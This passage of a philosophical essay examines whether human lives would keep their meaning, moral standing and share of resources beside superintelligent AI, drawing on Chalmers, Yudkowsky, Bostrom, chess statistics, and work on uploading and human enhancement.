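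Chalmers writes that inferiority threatens to greatly diminish the significance of human lives, but he doesn't separate these senses of significance or argue for the claim in either one. He allows that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer, so his worry can't only be about happiness. If a significant life is one that affects what happens in the world, he is probably right about humanity as a whole, because fewer important events would depend on people. If a significant life is one that matters morally, his claim depends on the premise called into doubt by the example of Ana's morphine.

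### The main characters

Yudkowsky defends something close to Chalmers's claim in *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay about Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels set in the Culture. The Culture is a society about 11,000 years old in which superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and the main population centres. Its people are rich, free and as beautiful as they choose to be, and they live in perfect health for about 400 years before choosing to die. According to *Consider Phlebas*, the first of the novels, the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from its own resources is the urge not to feel useless, so it sends agents to improve less advanced civilisations, sometimes in secret.

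Yudkowsky compares the Culture with C. S. Lewis's Narnia. In *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children fight the White Witch alongside the lion Aslan, but Aslan musters the army and defeats her, so the children have little effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without the lion, and that the Culture has the same flaw.

Yudkowsky asks readers to compare two societies with the same technology, lifespan, wealth, freedom and opportunity. One of them also contains Minds, which take over the role of main character. If people would prefer the society without Minds, the Minds must make their lives worse in some way, since nothing else is different. Yudkowsky thinks the harm comes from having greater minds on the same "playing field". He doesn't think their mere existence does harm, because he believes the universe is big enough to contain a great many already.

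On this view, good works can't give the Culture's people the purpose they lack. The Minds could do the same work better and faster, so any role they leave to humans is a kind of gift. Rescuing people also stops being a purpose once nobody needs rescuing. Yudkowsky argues that either the Culture's way of life is good enough to need no further justification, or it ought to change.

He would delay creating new superintelligent minds while existing people gradually grew into greater minds. He would also prefer the first superintelligence to have no experiences, partly to avoid creating a being that might take over humanity's role. A lack of experiences seems to help with esteem more than usefulness. If an unconscious lion had defeated the White Witch, the children would have had just as little to do. For people to be useful, even an unconscious superintelligence would have to leave them some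 important work, and it would be cruel to do that with work such as curing cancer.

### What Yudkowsky's readers replied

One reader argues that people need the Minds to protect the Culture from ambitious humans, who have destroyed many societies in pursuit of power and glory. If so, Yudkowsky's two societies could not stay alike for long, because the one without Minds would eventually lose its peace. This is a good reason to want a protector, but the protector need not do everything else as well. Tegmark's gatekeeper could be adapted to stop tyrants while leaving medicine, science and politics to people.

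Another reader writes, "I will not be the main character of the story anyway", and sees no reason to care who is. *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly points out that most people never transform society or make a unique contribution to it. A chemistry teacher, for example, seldom suffers because Nobel laureates exist.

This is good evidence that people can live well while being far from the best. It is weaker evidence about whether they can live well without being useful, because Nobel laureates can't teach every chemistry class and a superintelligence could. People also take pride in what other humans achieve. Someone who knows no physics can be proud that humans reached the Moon, and might be less proud if a superintelligence had designed the rocket and flown it there.

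A third reader thinks Yudkowsky treats too many things as ends in themselves. When a tap breaks, most people call a plumber and don't mourn their lost self-reliance. People might feel the same way about much of what the Minds do for them. A person can also have a good life without being needed. A retired man who gardens, reads novels and sees his friends may do nothing that anyone depends on, but hardly anyone would call his life a failure because of it. It is less clear that such a life would be enough for everyone, from childhood on, with no working life to look back on.

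The Minds may not be the cause of the trouble. The commenter Julian Morrison thinks they are hardly better off than the humans, since a Mind can be a "celestial truck driver" or tinker at the edges of other people's civilisations. If the Minds vanished but the medicine and wealth remained, humans would have to do the Minds' work. They would be the main characters again, but they would have few serious problems left to solve. Some of what Yudkowsky dislikes about the Culture therefore comes from its success and would remain even if humans were not second to anyone.

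His argument also depends on a preference that some of his readers don't share. One complained that he was merely stating his intuitions. Yudkowsky answered that he doesn't know how to argue about what people value for its own sake except by describing things in a way that brings out the preference. This is reasonable, but it gives readers who would happily live beside the Minds no reason to think they are mistaken.

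### When effort is unnecessary

Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* imagines a world even more successful than the Culture and asks what people would live for. In a review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, and Bostrom thinks people could cope with that fairly well if schools and culture taught them to use leisure. In deep redundancy, effort is pointless even in private life. Tiny robots could exercise your muscles while you slept, and a machine could edit your brain so that you knew Greek without studying it.

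In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom suggests that the things people have to do give shape to their lives, much as an external skeleton gives shape to an insect's soft body. If people no longer needed to earn rent or brush their teeth, it is unclear what would provide that shape. He adds that a civilisation could in principle remove most such needs without superintelligent AI, by writing separate software for each task. People could then be unneeded without being second to anyone, though he expects this to happen through AI.

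Some common sources of purpose would survive deep redundancy much better than others.

| Source of purpose | Example | What happens when effort is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Providing for others | Earning a family's living | Disappears, because machines provide more |
| Solving the world's problems | Curing a disease | Disappears, because machines solve them sooner |
| Improving yourself | Getting fit or learning Greek | Survives only if you turn down the shortcut |
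| Appreciation | Listening to music or following a beautiful proof | Survives, and could become much richer |
| Games and challenges | Playing golf or climbing Everest | Survives, because shortcuts are against the rules |
| Things someone wants from you in particular | A wedding speech or a handmade gift | Survives for as long as they want it from you |
| Tradition | Fasting on Yom Kippur or honouring a grandmother's last wish | Survives, because a robot can't do it on your behalf |

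Games survive because players care how they reach the goal. Golfers could put the balls in the holes by hand, but they want to do it with clubs. One of Yudkowsky's readers recalls a similar point about art in Banks's *Look to Windward*. A famous composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says that it could, but that this takes nothing away from his achievement, and they go on to discuss people who climb mountains they could reach by helicopter.

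Bostrom recognises that such purposes may seem fake, since people would be inventing problems to solve. He answers that other people can supply purposes that are not arbitrary. If a friend wants you to speak at her wedding, a better speech from an AI won't give her what she wants. *Book Review* finds the extreme version gimmicky. In it, one person vows to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber can make a difference by cheering them up.

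In ordinary life, people can be useful to each other because of who they are. A dying man who wants his daughter beside him doesn't want a more skilled nurse in her place, and an AI could not replace her by becoming more capable. This kind of usefulness is the most likely to survive beside a superintelligence, although it affects families and friendships rather than the course of history.

People's need for one another could still shrink if they came to prefer the company of machines. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a friend who would rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but would choose the AI over some of her other friends. Bostrom isn't sure this would be bad. He suspects that a generation that grew up with artificial companions might see the objections to them as hang-ups. But each person who turned to an AI for company would need other people a little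 less.

Games might also suffer if people understood them too well. *Book Review* imagines a computer that knows every weightlifter's genes and best training plan, and can predict exactly how much each will lift in two years. A competition would then mainly reveal who had missed a session. If people could replace their bodies, the medal might go to whoever could afford the best one. The review favors setting aside places where the usual help isn't available and a climber who falls can die, an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly. An AI that respected such a place would have to decide whether to rescue an injured climber who changed her mind and called for help.

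On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton describes it, a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world. Most of these activities don't meet that standard, and people couldn't meet it if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists, and offers his own theory on which it can be. Hammerton thinks this theory deserves consideration, but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how much beauty or pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, which readers would need to know to judge the exchange.

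Even on Metz's theory, deep redundancy would leave the small achievements that depend on a particular person, though it would remove large ones such as ending a disease. The daughter at the bedside, for example, produces a comfort that no machine could.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Whether people would lose esteem depends on whom they compare themselves with, and chess offers some evidence about this. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and no human has had a realistic chance against the best chess programs for many years.

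The number of rated chess players kept growing after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, though many players might have given up if they had measured themselves against machines. OlimpBase, an archive of the international chess federation's rating lists, shows 15,537 rated players in July 1994, 24,085 in July 1997 and 35,230 in July 2000. The number grew by 55% in the three years up to the victory and by 46% in the three years after it. Growth slowed a little, but it had varied a good deal before.

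Friedel (2025), in *Chess Statistics Today*, reports that the list for standard chess had 502,209 players by June 2025. That is about 21 times the 1997 figure, but much of the increase comes from a rule change. The 1997 list left out players rated below about 2005, which excluded most club players, while today's includes many of them. The number of grandmasters is a fairer comparison. Friedel's figures are 524 for 1993 and at least 1,730 for 2025.

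Online chess has grown even faster. Chess.com had 10 million members in 2014, according to its page *Chess Stats*. It reached 100 million in December 2022 and 250 million in early 2026, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). The site's quarterly *The Board Report* (2026) gives an average of 9.7 million daily users for the first three months of the year. That was less than 4% of the membership, but 17.7% more daily users than a year earlier.

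Machines may not be the reason for this growth, since the internet made it easy to find an opponent and television brought in new players. But the figures show that a game can flourish long after machines have far surpassed its best human players. Someone who beats her brother for the first time is unlikely to care that her phone could beat them both. Official ratings also come from games against other people, and chess sites ban anyone who secretly uses a program to choose moves.

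The very best players may find this harder, because an amateur who was never going to be champion has much less to lose. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI defeat* reports that he saw himself as permanently second-best, and quotes him as saying that "my entire world was collapsing". Yet Lee (2024), in *8 years later* on Google's website, says that Go became even more popular in Korea after his defeat.

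Lee also says, in an MIT Technology Review article shared by the forum user smatovic (2026), that he learned Go as an art and that copying moves from an answer key is not art. This complaint isn't about rank, because the game he loved would have changed even if nobody had ever compared him with AlphaGo.

Chess and Go are also unusually favourable cases, because people have always played them for their own sake rather than to produce something others need. Someone who became a doctor to save lives has more to lose when a machine becomes better at saving them. The young mathematicians who told Brandenberger and colleagues that they had become less likely to stay in the field may be a better guide to work that people value for its results, though worries about finding a job probably also influenced them.

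### Minds with stronger moral claims

Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* criticises *Deep Utopia* for never exploring how anything other than humans would fare at technological maturity. Shulman and Bostrom had already written about this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), which argues that some digital minds could have much stronger moral claims than any human. They assume that machines can have moral status, through consciousness or something else. A superintelligence without moral status could surpass people in every ability and still have no claim on them.

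They distinguish two kinds of mind that would have stronger claims than humans. A super-beneficiary gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A super-patient has a higher moral status, so its interests count for more than a human's equal interests. If there were only one dose of painkiller, a super-beneficiary should get it if the dose would relieve more suffering in it than in a human. A super-patient whose suffering counted ten times as much as a human's should get the dose even if the human were in five times as much pain.

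Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries because it is less controversial that they could exist. Digital minds might need much less to live on. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. A digital mind could also run faster, fitting a thousand years of experience into one calendar year. Its designers could free it from boredom and pain, or give it pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. If well-being consists in getting what you want, its designers could give it a wish that is very easy to satisfy, such as the wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

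Most of these advantages have little to do with intelligence. A blissful mind could be a super-beneficiary without being clever, and intelligence might not be enough to make a mind one if it felt nothing. Intelligence matters more on theories that count knowledge and achievement as parts of a good life, because a superintelligence could have far more of both. Even then, its claim would be stronger because it stood to gain more, not because intelligent beings deserve more.

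Shulman and Bostrom also list the ease of copying digital minds as one path to superhuman welfare. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this confuses the number of minds with the moral weight of each one. A thousand digital minds might outweigh one human, but so would a thousand humans. Being outnumbered doesn't make anyone morally inferior, although it can leave them with very little.

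### Dividing the resources

The simplest utilitarian view aims only at the greatest total well-being, so it implies that people ought to give everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. Many moral theories reject this because they hold that giving away all your own property is more than morality requires, and that taking other people's is wrong. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary principles of fairness could be nearly as dangerous.

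Suppose a world government splits $80 trillion a year equally as a basic income. Eight billion humans would get $10,000 each. If 792 billion digital minds then qualified, everyone would get $100, which might be plenty for a digital mind but would not keep a human alive. With equal votes, humans would have 1% of the electorate and could not change the system, even though no one had treated them as inferior at any stage.

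Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. For someone who cares only about total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as owning everything themselves, because the economy would be so vast. If humans received 0.01% of the Sun's output, they would have more than 200,000 times the energy of the sunlight that now reaches the Earth. People could be extremely well off with this share, but if it never grew, the arrangement would also fit the definition of permanent disempowerment.

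The hard part would be making the bargain last when one side was far more numerous and capable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the bargain. Many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to make them respectful, but they see two differences between that and designing digital minds. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and they might be able to do so without creating the inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer.

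The lack of inner conflict is a weak defence on its own, because a slave designed to enjoy slavery would have no inner conflict either. The designers' demands on the minds matter more. Wanting to leave humans 0.01% of the resources is a very light burden if the minds are otherwise free to live as they like.

### Equal standing

Most modern societies already treat people as moral equals despite large differences in ability. A Nobel laureate gets one vote, and killing her is no worse a crime than killing someone who never learned to read. The philosopher John Rawls explained this equality by comparing people to points inside a circle. Some are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside. On this view, moral worth requires enough of some capacity, such as the ability to plan one's life, and having more of it makes no difference.

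If that is right, humans have full moral status and a superintelligence could not exceed it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan disagrees. He thinks a being could have a higher status than humans if it had far more of the mental capacities that are supposed to give humans theirs, since those capacities come in degrees. Defenders of equality can reply that these capacities matter because they give someone a life of their own to lose. A mind that planned a million years ahead might lose more by dying, which would make it a super-beneficiary without giving it a higher moral status.

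Equal status would not be enough to protect people, however. If a super-beneficiary would gain a hundred times as much from a loaf of bread as a human would, it should still get the loaf when everyone's interests count equally. Humans would also need a rule that nobody may take what a person needs to live decently just because someone else would gain more from it. Most people already accept something like this. For example, no court would give a widow's house to a family of six just because they would enjoy it more.

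Humans could not fairly keep such protections to themselves. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist, though they are careful about how to apply it. A digital mind very like a human would therefore be entitled to the same protections.

An AI with equal status need not be allowed to copy itself without limit and claim an income and a vote for each copy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely restrict the practice, perhaps by making parents set aside enough money for each child beforehand. If people could duplicate themselves before elections, the duplicates might have to share one vote. Rules that would be fair to humans with these powers should also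 be fair to digital minds, and they would keep a basic income from collapsing without ranking anyone below anyone else.

The way people treat animals makes it harder to argue that humans and a superintelligence would have equal standing. Many people who eat pigs would say that a pig matters less than a person because it can't reason or plan as well. They then accept that ability affects moral worth, at least below the human level, and need a reason why it would stop doing so above that level. Rawls's circle, in which everyone inside counts equally, offers one, but only if its edge falls between pigs and people and it contains no smaller circle that only a superintelligence could enter.

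## Whether humans could catch up

People would have less need to argue for equal standing if they stopped being inferior to AI. Chalmers's preferred option, integration, would make them superintelligent too. They could improve their brains biologically, connect them to computers, gradually replace them with artificial parts, or upload them and enhance the copies. How much of the gap each route could close depends mainly on how much of the living brain it keeps.

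### Choosing and editing genes

Companies already sell embryo selection. An IVF clinic produces several embryos, a company scores the DNA of each one, and the parents choose which to implant. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a new model for scoring embryos for intelligence. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company expects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. By that estimate, choosing would gain parents about 7 points, because without it they would get an average embryo rather than the lowest. A 2019 study put the gain at about 3 points. An advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. In December 2025 the main American society of fertility doctors advised clinics against using such screening for now.

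Even if Nucleus is right, selection is very slow. If every generation gained 7 points and a generation took 25 years, adding 100 points would take more than 350 years. Children born from embryos chosen this year will finish school in the mid-2040s. Selection might bring more people up to the level of the cleverest humans, but a superintelligence is by definition far beyond them, and a clever person's neurons are about as slow as anyone else's.

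Gene editing could go further, since it could introduce variants that neither parent has, but it is at a much earlier stage. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that making babies from edited embryos is illegal in the United States, and that the start-up Origin Genomics, which aims to prevent inherited diseases, is still testing its editors on cells. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes open interest in a more ambitious goal, engineering smarter humans, at a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, California. One of the meeting's organisers has ties to the rationalists, an online community that worries a great deal about AI.

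Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects gains from editing embryos to build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He hopes adults will move faster by editing their own genes, with AI to simulate each change beforehand. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites mice with extra copies of one gene, which learned better than other mice but also seemed to feel more pain. Testing such a change properly in humans would take decades because humans live so long. A superintelligence could shorten the trials, though probably not to the few days it might need to test a change to itself.

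### Brain implants

Brain implants could narrow the gap in communication. Neuralink puts thin electrode threads into the part of the brain that controls the hands. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, software turns the neural activity into cursor movements. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives the company's own figures from January. Several participants had reached 8 to 10 bits (yes-or-no choices) per second, the same range as an able-bodied person using a mouse. Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

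These results are wonderful for people who can't move their hands, but they only bring those people level with people who can. The implant is still experimental. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 American regulators allowed Neuralink to begin the kind of trial that could later support an application for approval. A little over 30 people had taken part in its earlier work.

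In *The Merge*, Vance recounts Musk's view that implants could lead to humans and machines becoming one. A better connection would help, but it would not make the brain think faster. If an implant cut the time needed to ask a question from five seconds to half a second, that half second would still be like 83 minutes for an AI that thinks ten thousand times as fast as a person. The person would then have to think about the answer at the usual speed.

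The machine could do more of the thinking instead. Somebody with an implant might remember every book ever written and do calculus without effort. The combined system could be extremely capable, but the living brain would do a smaller and smaller share of the thinking.

### Why the living brain may have to go

Chalmers argues in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. Arithmetic supports him on speed. If half the steps in a thought still pass through neurons, making the other half instantaneous only doubles the speed of the thought. To think ten thousand times as fast, a person could leave no more than one step in ten thousand to neurons.

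Chalmers describes a gradual way to get there. A tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, and then replaces it. Other robots do the same until no living neurons remain, and a computer may by then be doing all the processing. Nobody can build such a robot, and the nearest recent work uses living tissue. *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) describes mice whose cortex, the outer layer of the brain, researchers grew from human-derived cells. The mice are meant for studying brain disease. Their grafts suggest that a brain can use replacement tissue, but replacing neurons with other neurons doesn't make anyone think at machine speed.

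Uploading could also be done by scanning, for example by freezing a brain, slicing it thinly, recording every neuron and connection, and loading the result into a simulation. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simulated fruit fly brain of about 139,000 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the simulated brain can't form memories because the simulation has no rules for changing its own connections. A human upload with the same defect couldn't learn, so it couldn't catch up with the AI.

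Eon wants to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as the fly's. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and $100 million, thanks to better microscopy and AI that traces neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the same price per neuron a map would cost around $120 billion. A human brain will still likely run on a computer within a few decades, according to the essay.

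Other projects simulate brains without copying any particular person's. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons. Researchers built it from databases of cell types and connections and ran it on a Japanese supercomputer. Stanford researchers plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that this is feasible. Such models might be very useful to medicine, but a person hoping to catch up would need a copy of their own brain.

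If uploading worked, uploaded people could run faster on better hardware and copy themselves, which would close two of the three gaps between humans and machines. Closing the third, in quality of thought, would also require redesigning the mind, and no one knows how to do that.

### Would the upload be conscious?

If uploads have no experiences, uploading everyone would leave nobody to enjoy catching up with the AI. Pearce thinks digital computers are "still zombies" as far as anyone can tell, and that researchers have no idea how to program experience. He expects humanity's descendants to keep a living brain and use digital intelligence as a tool. If he is right, people may have to choose between staying conscious and thinking as fast as a machine.

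Chalmers thinks an upload could be conscious. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but the same is true of neurons. In his main argument, he imagines replacing a brain one neuron at a time with parts that do exactly what the neurons did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. The person's consciousness must then disappear suddenly, fade gradually or stay.

If replacing a person's neurons one by one made consciousness disappear suddenly, a single replacement would turn a fully conscious person into an unconscious one. If consciousness faded instead, someone halfway through might see only in black and white while praising the red of a sunset and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would remain.

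People are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience, which weakens Chalmers's argument but doesn't refute it. Some patients who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see, but they walk into furniture and make up excuses for it, whereas Chalmers's half-replaced person makes no mistakes.

His assumption that each part is a perfect substitute is more doubtful in practice. The simulated fly walks convincingly even though its brain lacks something as basic as learning. Engineers could likewise leave out something that experience depends on and not notice, because the upload would still talk normally.

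### Would it be you?

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a scanner that copies a man called Dave without harming him, so that there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is still Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and create a very good copy of him.

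Chalmers gives an equally persuasive argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work identically. Losing 1% surely doesn't kill him, so he survives the first month. By the same reasoning he survives each later month, so after 100 months he is fully uploaded and still Dave. The doctors could then make the same replacements in hours, minutes or seconds, and there is no obvious speed at which the procedure would start to kill him.

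The two conclusions can't both be true. One way out is to say that the steps in between matter, as they may for a ship whose owner replaces every plank over the years. Another is to say that Dave splits in two when the scanner copies him, and survives in a sense as both. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and 31% thought the person would die.

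Becoming superintelligent raises the problem again, because the resulting mind might have almost nothing in common with the original person. Chalmers thinks that people could survive this too, provided each stage is psychologically continuous with the last. If so, people who want to survive have to change slowly, while an AI that doesn't care whether it remains the same individual could redesign itself overnight.

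### Three ways the race could go

A late starter might catch up in some kinds of race but can't in others. Suppose that uploaded humans begin with a capability of 1 and the AI with 1,000. The figures below are illustrative.

| How both sides grow | Humans after 20 years | AI after 20 years | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every year | About 1 million | About 1 billion | 1,000 times |
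| Humans double, AI triples | About 1 million | About 3.5 trillion | 3.3 million times |
| Both double, but neither can exceed 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | None |

If the AI starts about a thousand times more capable than humans and both double their capability every year, humans reach the AI's starting point after ten years. By then the AI has also improved a thousandfold, so humans always stay ten years behind. If the AI triples its capability every year while humans double theirs, humans fall further behind each year, even though they are improving faster than any humans in history. This seems the most likely of the three cases while there is still a lot to discover, since a more capable mind should be better at improving itself.

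A follower can sometimes grow faster than the leader by copying. Poor countries have done this by importing machines that rich countries took decades to invent. If the AI handed over its methods, human abilities might triple while the AI's doubled, and humans would catch up after about 17 years. But they could copy only what the AI chose to share, and once they had copied everything, they would have to make their own discoveries.

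If there is a ceiling, a late starter can catch up without such help. In the table, the AI reaches its limit after ten years and humans reach theirs after twenty. Physics probably does set a ceiling on technology, and Nesov expects a superintelligence to reach it quickly by cosmic standards. One of Yudkowsky's readers jokes that humans can catch up with the Culture's Minds if knowledge isn't infinite. Some knowledge may well be infinite, since mathematicians will never run out of theorems. But a lead of a trillion theorems would matter much less than a lead in energy or weapons.

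A ceiling on intelligence would also help people who die before uploading becomes possible, because someone who returned a thousand years late could still reach it. Chalmers considers freezing brains for later scanning, or having a superintelligence reconstruct people from their writings, videos and medical records. But nobody knows whether a frozen brain keeps enough information to restore the person, and someone rebuilt from videos might be only a good imitation.

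### A lower ceiling for humans

The table gives both sides the same ceiling, which assumes they have the same resources. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that a given amount of matter can do only so much computation, however good the technology. If the AI leaves humans a small share of resources, that share limits how far they and their descendants can grow. Suppose humans get the 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If capability is proportional to resources, the AI's ceiling is still about a million, but the human ceiling is only 100, well below the AI's starting level.

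Intelligence may not be proportional to resources. A mind with a thousand times more hardware might be only twice as good at most tasks. In that case, having a small share of resources would handicap humans less. But humans would remain short of resources. Nesov considers a time long after the stars have gone out, when even the largest civilisations will run short of energy. A civilisation with a tiny share would have to shrink or end sooner.

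He would therefore prefer that humanity not fall behind. It could refuse to build a rival and become superintelligent itself, perhaps in as little as 1,000 years. If a galaxy passes out of reach every three years, humanity would lose about 330 of the four billion it could otherwise claim by waiting that long. People alive now would lose the most, because nearly all of them would die before the enhancements arrived. Nesov mentions freezing their brains as a partial answer, though few people have wanted this so far.

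### One mind against another

Even if human civilisation stayed far smaller than the AI's, the largest human minds might grow to a size comparable to the AI's largest minds. Adding hardware helps a mind only if its parts can communicate. If a mind were spread over the Sun and the next star, a signal would take at least eight and a half years to travel from one half to the other and back. Nesov infers that a single mind can't usefully grow much beyond the matter it can gather around one star. An AI that owned a billion stars would be more like a society than an individual.

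This limit applies within a solar system too. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. To a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster than people do, that would feel like nearly four months. A mind has to be small to think quickly, and small minds need few resources. Humans would probably have the resources for fast minds as good as any the AI has, though not nearly as many.

Humans could match the AI's largest minds only if they had whole stars to use. If they were confined to the sunlight that now reaches the Earth, a mind that used the whole Sun would have about two billion times as much energy as all of them together. But even a small share of the reachable universe would include many stars. If its four billion galaxies have a hundred billion stars each, a trillionth of them is 400 million stars, or one for every twenty people alive today. With 0.01%, everyone could have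 five million.

Parity between individuals is therefore much more plausible than parity between civilisations, provided that the AI lets people use their enhanced abilities. It might not, because its guards would have good reason to treat an enhanced human as a rival. Even someone who matched any AI in conversation and in science would be badly outnumbered, and humanity as a whole could still own only a trillionth of everything.

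### Growing at a good pace

Even if people could become superintelligent quickly, Yudkowsky thinks in *Amputation of Destiny* that they should grow at a "eudaimonic" rate, meaning one that is good for them. A woman who became a Mind overnight might lose interest in her husband, her work and everything she had hoped to do with her new abilities. If she took five hundred years, she could enjoy each stage and bring her friends with her. Yudkowsky thinks the people in Banks's Culture should grow this way, and he finds it odd that they get no smarter over four centuries.

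A reader called Zubon objects that, among billions of people, a few will sincerely find it best to increase their intelligence as fast as possible. The first to rise could then become humanity's new superior and make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, just as a superintelligent AI would have. Zubon adds that it would be strange to restrict one person's intelligence just because other people weren't ready for anyone so clever.

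Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence in overall control could isolate people who grow too fast, or slow down their experience of time. Suppose Mei wants to double her abilities every year, while her neighbours prefer to double theirs every ten. After twenty years, she would be about a million times as capable as when she began, and they would be four times as capable. If the superintelligence ran her uploaded mind at a tenth of its normal speed, she would still double her abilities every year she experienced, but she would experience only two years in that time and become four times as capable, like her neighbours.

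Other readers saw problems with this. Mei might not want to miss eighteen years of her neighbours' lives. People who run at different speeds can hardly talk to one another, so society would split into groups. Those who started with more ability, or were allowed to grow faster, could stay ahead permanently and become a higher caste. The superintelligence could avoid that by raising everyone to the same level on the same day, but one reader complained that nobody could then ever stand out except by luck.

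That last complaint is weak, since people with equal abilities would still have different interests and work harder at some things than others. The danger of a caste is more serious. The caste would be temporary if everyone eventually reached the same ceiling and nobody could seize other people's resources on the way up. Somebody therefore has to stop the fastest from seizing them, and in Yudkowsky's proposal the superintelligence does this. People would grow up under a power that could dominate them, at least until they could take over from it.

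### Improving together

A less drastic proposal would keep people involved as AI advances. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, argue against building AI that improves itself without human help. They want companies to train and test AI on how well it does research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the results. People and AI would make each other more capable. Weston and Foerster hope this collaboration would later extend beyond AI research to other sciences and to society's problems.

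They call the goal "co-superintelligence", meaning that AI would help people achieve more than they now can. It differs from integration in Chalmers's sense because people's own minds need not become superintelligent. A doctor who could cure any disease by consulting an AI would lose that ability if the AI stopped answering.

Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. Suppose that a researcher and an AI each supply half of a team's useful ideas this year. The researcher then improves by 10% a year, an extraordinary rate, while the AI's contribution doubles each year. After ten years she is 2.6 times as productive as before but supplies only about one in 400 of the team's useful ideas.

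She might still be worth including, because she could notice that the project was heading toward a result people wouldn't want, and one such objection might matter more than 400 technical ideas. Weston and Foerster make a good case that people have more chances to steer research they take part in. But they also argue that including people is the fastest way to superintelligence, which is true only while AI needs their help. Once she slowed the team down more than she contributed, a company that wanted to win would have a reason to leave her out. Working together could keep people informed and involved as AI improves, but it doesn't give them a way to keep up with it.

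### Those who decline

Some people would refuse to be enhanced even if every method worked. Anyone who believes that uploading is death has a strong reason to refuse, and others may like the lives they have. Chalmers would choose gradual uploading over continuing in "an increasingly slow biological embodiment". The body would seem slower only because everyone else had sped up. If someone's sister were uploaded and thought ten thousand times faster, a one-hour family lunch would feel to her like more than a year unless she slowed herself down for it.

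People who declined enhancement would be inferior to their enhanced relatives as well as to the AI. This seems less objectionable than inferiority that nobody can escape, because they would have chosen it, but the choice might not be very free. Yudkowsky points out that people who compete with fast growers may have to grow faster than they would like to keep up. If nobody would hire an unenhanced lawyer or sell her land at a price she could afford, she might upload herself mainly to support herself financially.

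The Amish show that a community can turn down much of modern technology and still flourish inside a far richer society. American law protects their property, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish buy land and sell furniture in the same markets as everyone else. An unenhanced community might be unable to do that, so it would probably need a guaranteed share of land and energy, though supporting human bodies would take very little of what an advanced civilisation had.

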